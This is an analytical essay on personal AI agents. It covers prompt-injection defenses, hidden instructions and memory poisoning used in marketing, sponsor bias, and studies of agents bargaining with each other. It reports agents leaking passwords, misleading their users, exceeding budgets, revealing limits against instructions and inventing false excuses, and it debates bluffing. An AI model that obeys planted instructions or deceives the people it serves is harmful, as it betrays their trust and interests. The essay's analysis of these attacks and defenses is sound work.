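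CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, has the model write a short program for the whole task. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a separate layer of software then checks every tool call, based partly on where the data came from. A simple list of permitted tools leaves a gap, because an attacker can try to get an agent that is allowed to send email to put private data into a normal-looking message. CaMeL can block that message because of the data's origin. The same paper criticises CaMeL's restricted version of Python because some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

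The caterer's tasting shows the drawback of such a design. Before opening the client's email, her agent could plan to extract a date from it, look that date up in the calendar and send one of two prepared replies. If the software accepts only a date from the reading model, the worst a hostile email can do is supply a wrong one. But if a client also asks about nut allergies, the plan doesn't cover that question, and the agent has to leave it to the caterer.

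Letting the agent write the reply freely would bring back some of the danger. A model that had read both the email and the calendar might include her other clients' appointments in the reply. The reply would go to the sender, as planned, but here the sender is the attacker. Preventing this requires checking the data as well as the plan.

"Deal with my inbox" is harder still, because what needs doing depends on what the messages contain, so the agent can't complete a useful plan before reading them. These designs therefore protect routine jobs best and offer the least protection for the open-ended help that attracts people to personal agents. OpenAI similarly warns users against instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" and recommends specific tasks.

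### Is it social engineering?

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares prompt injection to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away money or secrets. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering. One email that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like a routine follow-up about staff changes and succeeded in half of OpenAI's tests. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss such emails because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

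OpenAI then compares agents to customer support staff, whom customers may deceive. A company trains these employees, but it also limits the refunds each one can give because it expects some customers to fool them. Developers should likewise limit what an agent can do, so that a successful attack causes little damage. In ChatGPT, a safeguard called Safe Url checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, which helps only if the user reads the data before confirming.

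Varonis' tests support the comparison. Pinchy recognised a technical trap that many employees would have missed, but then gave passwords to a man who said he was in a hurry. Many of the winning emails in the contest also read like ordinary office mail. However, the top teams frequently used text that imitated the hidden markers separating the user's words from other material, which would mean nothing to a person. Prompt injection therefore includes social engineering but also other attacks, which training an agent to recognise con artists would not stop.

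Comparing agents to employees also understates the risk in one respect. Employees differ, so a lie that fools one may not fool another, who may mention it to a colleague. Agents that run on the same model have much the same weaknesses. An attacker can test emails on his own copy of the agent until one works, and the first user he sends it to gets no warning from earlier victims.

OpenAI's practical conclusion holds even without the comparison, because if a small share of attacks will succeed whatever the developer does, the damage from each one matters as much as the success rate. It is harder to say whether developers can limit every kind of damage.

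It is fairly easy to limit how much money an attacker can take. If an agent may refund at most $50 a day, an attacker who controls it for a day gets at most $50. A cap like this doesn't work for secrets, because one password-reset email may be enough to take over an account, and a leak can't be undone. The limit has to apply instead to what the agent can access or where it can send things. Varonis suggests two rules, either of which would probably have stopped Dan: an agent handling a stranger's email should have access to less data than one answering its user, and it should not write to new addresses without a person's approval.

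The rule about new addresses would be awkward for the caterer, because new clients are strangers and she wants them answered quickly. Limiting the data her agent can see suits her better. While handling a first enquiry, the agent could see her price list and free dates, but not the rest of her mailbox. A hostile sender could then learn little that she wouldn't have told any caller. But the agent would lose some useful context, such as an old email in which a regular client recommended her to the new client.

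False information is the hardest damage to contain. Wu and colleagues tested four attack goals and succeeded most often, in 79% of trials, at making the agent mislead its own user. Limits on spending money, sending email or opening links don't stop an agent from falsely telling the caterer that a client has cancelled. She may then act on it herself and give the date to someone else.

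## Marketing aimed at agents instead of people

Most people who write for someone else's agent are trying to sell something, not to attack. The agent may decide whether a customer hears about their product. Agent-facing content ranges from correctly labelled prices to prompt injections, and it is hard to say which practices between those two are fair.

### One toaster, four messages

Suppose a shop wants people's agents to choose its $50 toaster. It could write any of these:

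- *Accurate data.* Labelled fields give the price, number of slots, stock and return period.
- *True copy, reworded.* The shop tries many true descriptions on a model and keeps the one that wins most often.
- *A false endorsement.* The description claims that kitchen-appliance testers recommend the toaster, but no tester has seen it.
- *A hidden instruction.* Text that people can't see orders the agent to choose this toaster.

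The data gives the agent facts its user would want it to have. The reworded copy adds no facts but may still change the agent's choice. The false endorsement gives the agent a reason that isn't true. The hidden instruction gives no reason and works only if the agent treats the text as an order.

Invisible text isn't always manipulative, because people often can't see the data fields either. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports that agents reliably clicked adverts they had previously ignored after researchers added descriptive labels to the page's code, including some labels placed off-screen. Websites use the same kind of label to help blind readers.

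Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, study how sellers can sway shopping agents, and they treat truthfulness as the ethical limit. That rules out the invented testers but allows any true wording, which seems too permissive. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, yet OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred headphones described with the first sentence to matched ones described with the second until the first pair cost about 22% more. A user who learned that her agent had paid more because of that wording would not think it had a good reason.

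A better test is what the user would count as a reason. A seller informs an agent when he changes its choice by giving it a true fact that its user would count in the product's favour, and manipulates it when he tries to change its choice in some other way.

By this definition, a shop informs the agent when it supplies the data, and manipulates it when it uses the false endorsement or the hidden instruction. Rewording can do either. A shop that replaces "Wake up to happiness" with "toasts four slices at once" helps the agent find a fact. If it chooses "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" only because models overpay when they read that phrase, it is manipulating them, even though the sentence is true. An outsider often can't tell which the shop intended, so the definition is more useful to a shop deciding what to write than to a regulator. The shop could ask whether it would mind the customer seeing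 both versions and the reason for its choice.

### What marketers do now

MarTech's *Email marketing is becoming an agent-to-agent system* says that Gmail and Yahoo Mail now summarise and prioritise messages, so a carefully written subject line may never reach the customer. It recommends clear metadata, a consistent structure and wording that makes the email's purpose plain. For the toaster, that might mean replacing "Rise and shine!" with "20% off the four-slice toaster until Sunday", which most people would also find more useful. Marketers can also make the offer machine-readable. Gmail, for example, accepts a discount, its promo code and its expiry date as labelled data in the email's HTML.

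Like Salesforce, MarTech advises marketers to rely less on opens and to measure completed actions, such as booked meetings and processed returns. An email normally counts as opened when the recipient's software fetches a tiny image from the sender's server. Some mail programs fetch these images automatically, and an agent that reads only the text may never fetch them. Suppose a shop sends 10,000 emails, a fifth of the recipients read them, and 4,000 recipients have software that fetches every image. The shop will count 5,200 opens, though only 2,000 people read the email.

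Completed actions are harder to inflate, but a count of purchases includes those that agents made by mistake. A shop that wants to exclude these could count only the items that customers keep.

MarTech belongs to Semrush, which sells marketing software. The article is evidence of what marketers recommend, but it reports no test of whether the advice works. It also quotes the marketing analyst Christopher Penn as saying that models now recognise planted commands and don't follow them. That is too optimistic, since attacks from the Microsoft contest still worked on GPT-5 about 23% of the time.

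### Position, badges and price

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four. The user had asked only for a good product of some type, such as a stapler or a washing machine. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges, with 500 arrangements for each type of product. They then estimated how much weight each model gave to each feature. The chance that a model chooses product j is

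P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where Uⱼ is the sum of the weights for everything about that product, and the sum below the line runs over all eight. A badge with weight β multiplies the odds of a choice by e^β. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the "Overall Pick" badge a weight of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9 and raises a product's chance from 10% to 24%.

| Change to a product that the model chooses 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
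|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Move to top row with "Sponsored" label | 25% | 20% | 11% |

The last two rows follow from the published weights. They show that a better position more than makes up for a label that puts agents off, so an advertiser would still pay for a labelled placement. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents in shops whose interests differ from the buyer's, found the same with a newer model. When its mock shop put favoured products in labelled sponsored slots near the top, GPT-5.6 Sol, set to low reasoning effort, made the best purchase 63.3% of the time instead of 100%. Moving one inferior product into such a slot raised its sales from 0 to 48 in 60 trials.

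Position doesn't always matter this much. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that models recommended a hotel only 2 to 4 percentage points less often when it came lower in a list of five. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured the first hotel by about 26 points.

Accurate data doesn't guarantee a sale either. When Allouah and colleagues made one of several otherwise identical products slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

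The team also had a second model, which saw how well each product was selling, reword one product's description without inventing features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. The change wasn't statistically significant in three quarters of the cases, but in others it was large, reaching 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini. A seller who can test descriptions cheaply will keep only the ones that raise sales.

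### What one sentence is worth

A choice rate can hide how strong an influence is. If two different sentences each make an agent choose a product every time, they look equally strong. Buecheler and colleagues therefore raised the price of the product with the added sentence until the agent chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent chooses that product at a price premium of g, the sentence is worth

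PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

which is the smallest premium that brings the share down to a half. These are some of their results for headphones, as a percentage of the price. Jev is a decision model, like Nimble and Tev1 in Lucca's test of triage.

| Sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
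| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| 9 out of 10 keep it (against 1 out of 10 returns it) | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |

If the GPT-4o figures carried over to a $50 toaster, an expert recommendation would be worth about $10 and a low-stock warning about 80 cents. The figures are uncertain because the team tested only six pairs of headphones and results varied a lot between them. A low figure can also mean a model is very sensitive to price. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet also tended to choose the headphones that experts recommended, but it stopped choosing them once they cost slightly more.

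The models seem to judge whether a recommendation is relevant. For a coffee machine, praise from audio experts was worth 1.9% to GPT-4o, compared with 21.6% for praise from suitable experts. But a relevant recommendation can still be false. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave unknown skincare brands invented evidence, such as a clinical trial that never took place. Without this evidence, an unknown brand beat a famous one with identical specifications about 4% of the time. With it, the unknown brand won 55% of the time with Claude Sonnet, 69% with GPT-4o-mini and 99% with Gemini 3 Flash. Chu and Hou estimate that this kind of language is worth as much as a 15% discount.

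An agent could protect its user by giving more weight to claims it can check. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that models choosing between software tools gave checkable claims no extra weight. As long as that holds, an honest seller gains nothing by offering proof. Combining several kinds of praise raised a tool's share by 43 and 44 points in two small models.

These experiments all used product listings or lists of tools. An agent may read a marketing email without seeing competing products beside it, so the effects could be larger or smaller in email.

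### Do models prefer text that models wrote?

Sellers increasingly use models to write their copy, and the agents that read it may prefer it that way. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The published version (2025) covers 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and uses the same five models as writers and choosers. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Žatuchin (2026) recalculated the results from the original counts. For products, the five models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

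Žatuchin then checked whether each model especially favored its own writing. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no advantage. A seller's model-written text may therefore work on every agent, not just those that run on the same model.

The models are old, however, and Žatuchin re-analysed the existing trials without running new ones. The preference may also be limited to some kinds of writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, models that didn't know who had written two passages chose the one by an AI about half the time. When the researchers labelled it as AI-written, the share fell to around 40%. Models might therefore prefer GPT-4's product descriptions because they were orderly sales copy, which the human-written ones often weren't.

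If this preference persists, people who write their own copy will lose business. A caterer who writes her own menu descriptions could lose clients to a competitor whose food is no better, because the clients' agents prefer the competitor's copy.

### How agents treat adverts

In *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) sent four agents to a mock hotel-booking site with adverts. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's Operator, and each attempted each of ten tasks ten times, such as booking a cheap romantic holiday. The agents neither ignored nor avoided the adverts, and they used keywords and structured data more than images. An advert can lead to a purchase the user didn't ask for. GPT-4o completed 14 reservations in the 30 attempts where it was asked only to "find" or "look for" a hotel.

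### Recommendations planted in memory

Some companies have tried to influence what an assistant will recommend weeks later. Their websites carry a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary is an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Microsoft (2026) calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". It reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different such requests from 31 companies, including firms in health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products.

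On the toaster scale this is a hidden instruction, but the user delivers it herself. When she clicks the button, the company's text goes where her own requests go, so training a model to trust its user more than outsiders may not help. If the assistant saves the instruction, it can affect answers long after she has forgotten the click.

Microsoft didn't measure how often the attempts worked. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported. The 50 examples show that ordinary companies will use hidden instructions when the tools are free and easy to install, but they don't show how common the practice is, because Microsoft doesn't give the number of links it reviewed. According to Search Engine Journal, it was unclear whether AI companies would treat the practice as a breach of their rules.

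Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Developers could make this easier by asking the user before an assistant saves a preference for a company.

### Does exploiting a bias wrong the user?

It is clearly wrong to lie by inventing an endorsement or to take over someone else's agent with a hidden instruction, but it is less clear whether a shop wrongs anyone by choosing true words that exploit a model's bias. The argument that it does has three premises: the agent chooses for the user, the influence bypasses her reasons, and she can't notice it. If all three are true, the shop has changed what she buys without persuading her of anything.

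Search optimisation also works on software that stands between the shop and the customer, and few people object when a shop picks a page title that ranks well. But a searcher chooses between several results, whereas an agent may bring back only one toaster. Asking the customer to approve the purchase doesn't fully restore that choice. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, shows her the items and the total before she pays, but she couldn't tell from those that the toaster costs 20% more than an equally good one her agent rejected. An agent could also show her the runner-up and its price.

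Much ordinary advertising also sways people without giving them reasons to buy. A funny advert doesn't show that a toaster is any good, but it appeals to the customer's own sense of humour, and she may like the toaster more because of it. She gains nothing from her agent's bias towards phrases like "9 out of 10". However, if experts really do recommend a toaster, or 100,000 people really have bought it, many users would want their agent to take that into account.

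People often fail to notice advertising aimed directly at them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a selection in which a fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Participants scored 2.9% at identifying the promoted books when a search page placed them higher, and 17.9% when a chatbot actively promoted them. Users of agents are therefore not unusual in missing an influence, but they may have no listings to look at, as the people using the search page did.

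A sponsored label may not reach the user. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined servers that give agents tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%). But of the 6,499 adverts that reached an agent, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and about 65% of the links hid where they led. The model may also leave a label out of its answer, because the label is only text in its context. They propose a standard field for each advert, which the user's software could display whatever the model writes.

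One reply to the whole argument is that agents may resist emotional pressure better than people do, so their users could be better off. Three of the experiments support part of this. Low-stock warnings had little or no effect on most of the models that Buecheler's and Allouah's teams tested, and Chu and Hou also found them weak. But neither Buecheler's team nor Allouah's ran the same tests on people, and a stock warning is only one kind of emotional appeal. Even if people are better off using an agent, that doesn't excuse a seller who exploits it.

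A better defence of rewording is that agents are already biased. When Chu and Hou offered one famous skincare brand and nine unknown ones with identical specifications, the models chose the famous brand in all 670 trials. An unknown maker that rewords its description may be correcting that bias, and leaving the description unchanged wouldn't make the choice neutral. Competition also pushes brands to reword. Once some brands used authority claims, those that didn't got no recommendations. When all nine unknown brands used them, the famous one still won 93.8% of the time, so almost none of them gained.

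So the argument shows that rewording is wrong only when the seller relies on a quirk of the agent that gives the user no reason to buy. Even then, the wrong in a single purchase is usually small. If a caterer's competitors have all tuned their websites for agents, she has a fair excuse for tuning hers with true statements, but not for inventing an award. Agent developers are better placed than sellers to fix the problem because they can reduce the bias for every user at once.

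### One bias, many buyers

Advertisers have always looked for weaknesses that many people share, but copies of the same model have more weaknesses in common than people do. Suppose a new wording has a one-in-four chance of raising a toaster's share of sales by 20 points with any given model, and no effect otherwise. If a million buyers each used a different model, the wording would add about 50,000 sales. If they all used the same model, it would add either 200,000 or none. The seller can keep testing wordings on that model until one works, as an attacker can with hostile emails.

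Models differ in some of their biases. GPT-4o would pay far more than Claude Sonnet for an expert's recommendation, and the three models that Allouah and colleagues tested favoured products in different columns of the page. But all three were more likely to choose a product with the "Overall Pick" badge, and the models in *AI-AI Bias* all favoured product descriptions written by GPT-4. A market with several models therefore protects buyers against some biases but not others.

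A model update can also change these biases suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top, and sales in the mock shop shifted between products. A real shop could lose much of its business this way without having changed anything. An update that removes a bias would benefit users just as quickly, because it would apply to all their purchases.

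A shared bias may also distort the evidence that agents use later. All three models favoured products with more reviews. For GPT-4.1, doubling the number of reviews offset a 37% higher price. If a bias makes thousands of agents buy the same toaster, some of their users will review it, and later agents will see a product with many reviews. Those reviews would be honest, but their number would partly reflect the original bias.

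### When the agent's provider sells advertising

The company that runs an agent can instruct it to promote products, while a shop has to guess what will sway it. Salvi and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In ordinary search, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% did, an increase that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. Warning people and labelling the books lowered this to 55.5%, but that difference could also be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and the score for identifying the promoted books fell to 9.5%.

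It isn't clear how much this harmed anyone. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, only about a third of people kept it, and those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the others. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were no worse than the rest.

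The harm to the user is clearer when the sponsored option is worse. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose instructions mildly favoured a sponsor. In one test, the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. According to a summary by the marketing firm Goodie, 18 of 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%, so developers can evidently train models to put the user first more often.

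Users can partly defend themselves by adding a sentence to their request, if they know to do so. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier sponsorship experiments with twelve models and found that a sentence of about thirty tokens removed the effect in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful.

AI providers can favour their own products as well as those of advertisers. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models to rank AI companies' products and found that each model placed its own company's products about 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified. The bias was small but appeared with every provider they studied.

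None of these experiments shows that a personal agent on the market favours advertisers. But Meta and Google have an incentive to favour them, since both companies earn most of their revenue from advertising. Chu and Hou report that OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 for American users on its free and Go plans. OpenAI labels the adverts, places them below the answers and says that they don't influence the answers.

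That separation works when a person reads the answer and then decides what to buy. If the agent buys the toaster itself, there may be no answer to put an advert under. The provider has to keep advertisers' payments from influencing the agent's choice, or tell the user about them when the agent asks her to approve the purchase.

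## Bargaining and buying between agents

An agent buying a toaster from a shop only has to choose a good one, because the shop has fixed the price. Many other prices are negotiable, such as those for used goods, hired equipment and orders between firms. If the seller also uses an agent, the two agents may settle the price by email before either user reads a message.

### Forty dollars to divide

The caterer wants to hire serving dishes for a wedding and would pay up to $100. The hire firm would accept $60 or more. Economists call each limit a reservation price, the worst price that a party would still accept. The $40 gap between the limits is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. At a price p, the caterer gains 100 − p and the firm gains p − 60, so the price determines only how they divide the $40.

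At $80, the caterer and the firm each gain $20. If the caterer's agent is weaker than the firm's and settles at $88, the price is only 10% higher, but her gain falls 40%, from $20 to $12. Her agent can truthfully report that it got the dishes for $12 less than her limit. She doesn't know the firm's limit, so she can't tell from the completed deal that a better price was possible.

A tougher agent isn't always better for her. If it holds out for $58, the firm will refuse and she will gain nothing. Comparing agents fairly therefore means counting the deals they fail to make as well as the prices they agree on.

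### The first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft to study what happens when agents act for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents search for a business, write to its agent, receive proposals and pay. In the larger version, 100 customers chose among 300 invented restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a plate of flautas and outdoor seating, and a purchase that lacked even one of them was worth nothing to that customer.

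When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gains for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. In the restaurant market, going from 3 search results to 100 cut customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents wrote to only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

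Every model favoured the first proposal it received. First proposals won between 60% and 100% of the time, while third proposals mostly won close to 0%. This harms the user only when a later offer is better, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that it helps explain why more choice led to worse purchases. If the bias persists, a hire firm could win more orders by answering faster than by lowering its price. The remedy is easy for an email agent, because its user can usually wait an hour. The software could hold all the quotes until a deadline and then show them to the model together.

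The researchers also had some sellers cheat by claiming false awards, inventing reviews, spreading scare stories about competitors or using prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest seller.

### When a weaker agent meets a stronger one

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents negotiate over 50 real products, including cars, electronic devices and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Testing every pairing with each product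 and budget took 20,250 negotiations.

DeepSeek-R1 got an average discount of 6.1% when buying from a copy of itself, while GPT-3.5 got 3.0% from the same seller. Zhu and colleagues describe this as overpaying by about 2%, but it means the weaker buyer lost half the discount. Weaker sellers did worse. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from them, the average price was 7% to 14% lower than when it bought from its own copy. The paper calls this a loss of profit, but the figures measure the price paid, so the percentage loss of profit was larger. If goods cost a seller 80% of their price, the average price cut of 9.5% takes nearly half the profit. All these comparisons use only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

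Some agents exceeded their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did so in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and o3 in 2.7%. GPT-4o-mini did so least often, in 0.4% of cases, but it closed too few deals as a seller to earn much. Keeping to a budget and bargaining well therefore seem to be separate abilities.

Larger budgets made buyers' agents bargain less hard. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points lower with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Some of that gap arises because an agent with a budget below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But several models sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it. This often happened after the seller's agent asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary.

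### One model with 253 sets of instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study, is the largest of these experiments. It used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, for every agent and varied the instructions, which were written by 253 people from more than 50 countries. Each agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. In the lease and job negotiations, the two sides could increase their combined gain by conceding on different points.

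In the lease and job talks, agents with warm instructions, which stressed friendliness and empathy, reached deals more often and so earned more overall, although they got less from the deals they made. Agents with dominant instructions got more from the deals they made. Suppose hiring the caterer's dishes is worth $100 to a customer. A warm agent gets them for $88 nine times out of ten, and a dominant agent gets them for $76 but fails six times out of ten. The warm agent gains her $10.80 on average and the dominant one $9.60, even though the $76 price looks better. Participants in the tournament chose their own style, so the warm instructions may also have been better in other ways.

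In a negotiation tournament between AI agents, the agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its counterparts reveal their positions, then pushed back whenever they offered less than they had revealed. Its counterparts rated the experience among the worst 4% in the tournament. The best all-round agent planned each negotiation in private first and had safeguards to stop others from extracting the plan. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed.

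Each negotiation in the tournament was a single encounter, so no agent's reputation affected its later deals. But the caterer orders from the same hire firm every month. If she gains $20 an order, she gains $240 a year. An agent that bargained harder might raise this to $28 an order, but if the firm stopped dealing with her after eight orders, she would gain only $224 that year.

### Trading real belongings

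Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their possessions. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, the company's chat system, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

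All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. Three other markets ran alongside it, but nobody carried out their deals. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. People with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the difference may come from finding keener customers rather than from better haggling.

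The employees didn't know which model had represented them. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on average. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness scores support this, but 28 people are too few to be sure, since the true share who would prefer their Opus results could be between about 40% and 80%.

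An employee who sells a bike for $38 and thinks the price is fair may well be right. She isn't careless for failing to realize that another agent would have got $65, because she has no way to know that.

### Where the results agree

Zhu's team and Anthropic both found that stronger agents gain at the expense of weaker ones, though they used different models and very different goods. In Zhu's simulation, the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's, perhaps because a competent seller could defend the retail price that both sides knew. In Anthropic's office, buyers and sellers lost about the same amount by having a weaker model.

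The evidence conflicts on whether instructions affect how well an agent bargains. In Anthropic's experiment, people who asked their agents to bargain aggressively did no better, once the analysis allowed for their higher asking prices. Instructions had clear effects in the MIT tournament, but its participants had days to test and refine them, while Anthropic's employees only mentioned a style in a short interview. The finding that users may not notice a weak agent comes from one company's staff, because the agents in the other experiments did not act for real users.

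A stronger agent may not always get a better price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) ranks o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest, but as buyers they took only 42% to 50% of the surplus. Their advantage was that this share stayed steady at every price level, while weaker models did well in some ranges and badly in others.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, found that GPT-5.2 as a buyer left more of the surplus to the seller than weaker OpenAI models did. It concludes that a more capable buying agent doesn't necessarily get its user more. This would contradict the findings of Zhu's team and Anthropic only if GPT-5.2 faced the same sellers as the weaker models. If each model bargained with its own copy, the result shows how equally capable agents split the surplus, and is weak evidence of what happens when one side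 has the better agent. Both papers predate the personal agents of autumn 2026, so neither tests the models those agents use.

### May an agent bluff for its user?

An agent is loyal if it bargains only for its user's aims, which may not include the lowest price. One Anthropic employee asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle, because it would be dealing with his colleagues. An agent that accepted an even split was serving him loyally. But if a user had asked for the cheapest deal, an agent that quietly gave the seller a larger share would be disloyal, and she would have trouble finding out. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* describes a user in this position, who gets a price she likes but can't see whether it was the best offer or whether her agent favoured a sponsor.

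Loyalty can conflict with honesty towards the counterparty, and with keeping the user's limit confidential. Suppose the caterer's agent, with its $100 limit, sends one of these messages to the hire firm:

| Message | Helps the caterer? | Keeps her limit private? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you do $70?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "She can pay up to $100." | Rarely | No | Yes |
| "$75 is the most she can pay." | Sometimes | Yes | No |
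| "Another firm has offered $70." (None has.) | Sometimes | Yes | No |

The false limit of $75 is harder to judge. People routinely bluff about their limits, and experienced negotiators don't take them literally. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers reflect this convention and ordinarily don't treat a party's claims about what it would settle for as statements of fact. An agent that never bluffed might leave its user at a disadvantage against negotiators who did.

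But the convention is fair only if both sides know it. The firm's agent may take the claim literally, and so may a person who assumes that software wouldn't lie about a number. The bluff can also hurt the caterer, because if the firm won't go below $78, it may end the talks when she claims she can't go above $75, and she loses a deal that would have gained her $22. The email would also remain in her sent folder, under her name.

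The agent can get her most of the benefit by not revealing her limit. Without saying anything false, it can open at $70, argue that the dishes are old and decline to discuss her budget. It should state a false limit only if she has told it to bluff and the other side probably knows that bluffing about limits is conventional. It should never invent a rival offer, because the firm may cut its price believing the offer is real.

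Agents also say false things that have no bargaining purpose. In Anthropic's market, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The false excuse did no harm, and the outing took place. But if an agent selling a van similarly invented a recent safety inspection, it could lead to a fatal accident.

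### May it reveal the limit to close quickly?

An agent in Anthropic's market began its search for a bike by announcing that it had up to $100. The seller's agent first suggested about $75, and the buyer's agent got the bike for $65, so the disclosure doesn't seem to have cost its user much. It also revealed little, because everyone in that market had received $100. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which some buyers paid more than the retail price, better shows what can happen when a seller sets out to use that information.

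Sometimes a user would rather pay more than wait. Suppose the wedding is tomorrow and only one firm still has dishes. The caterer's agent could offer $100 for delivery tonight without saying that this is her limit. The firm would have as much reason to accept as if it knew her limit, and the caterer could still bargain from a lower price next month.

An agent can reveal its price limit without stating it. If it accepts every price up to the limit and refuses every price above it, a seller who can keep asking needs only seven answers to narrow a limit between $0 and $100 to a range of less than a dollar. This is easier by email than by phone because the seller can ask under several names.

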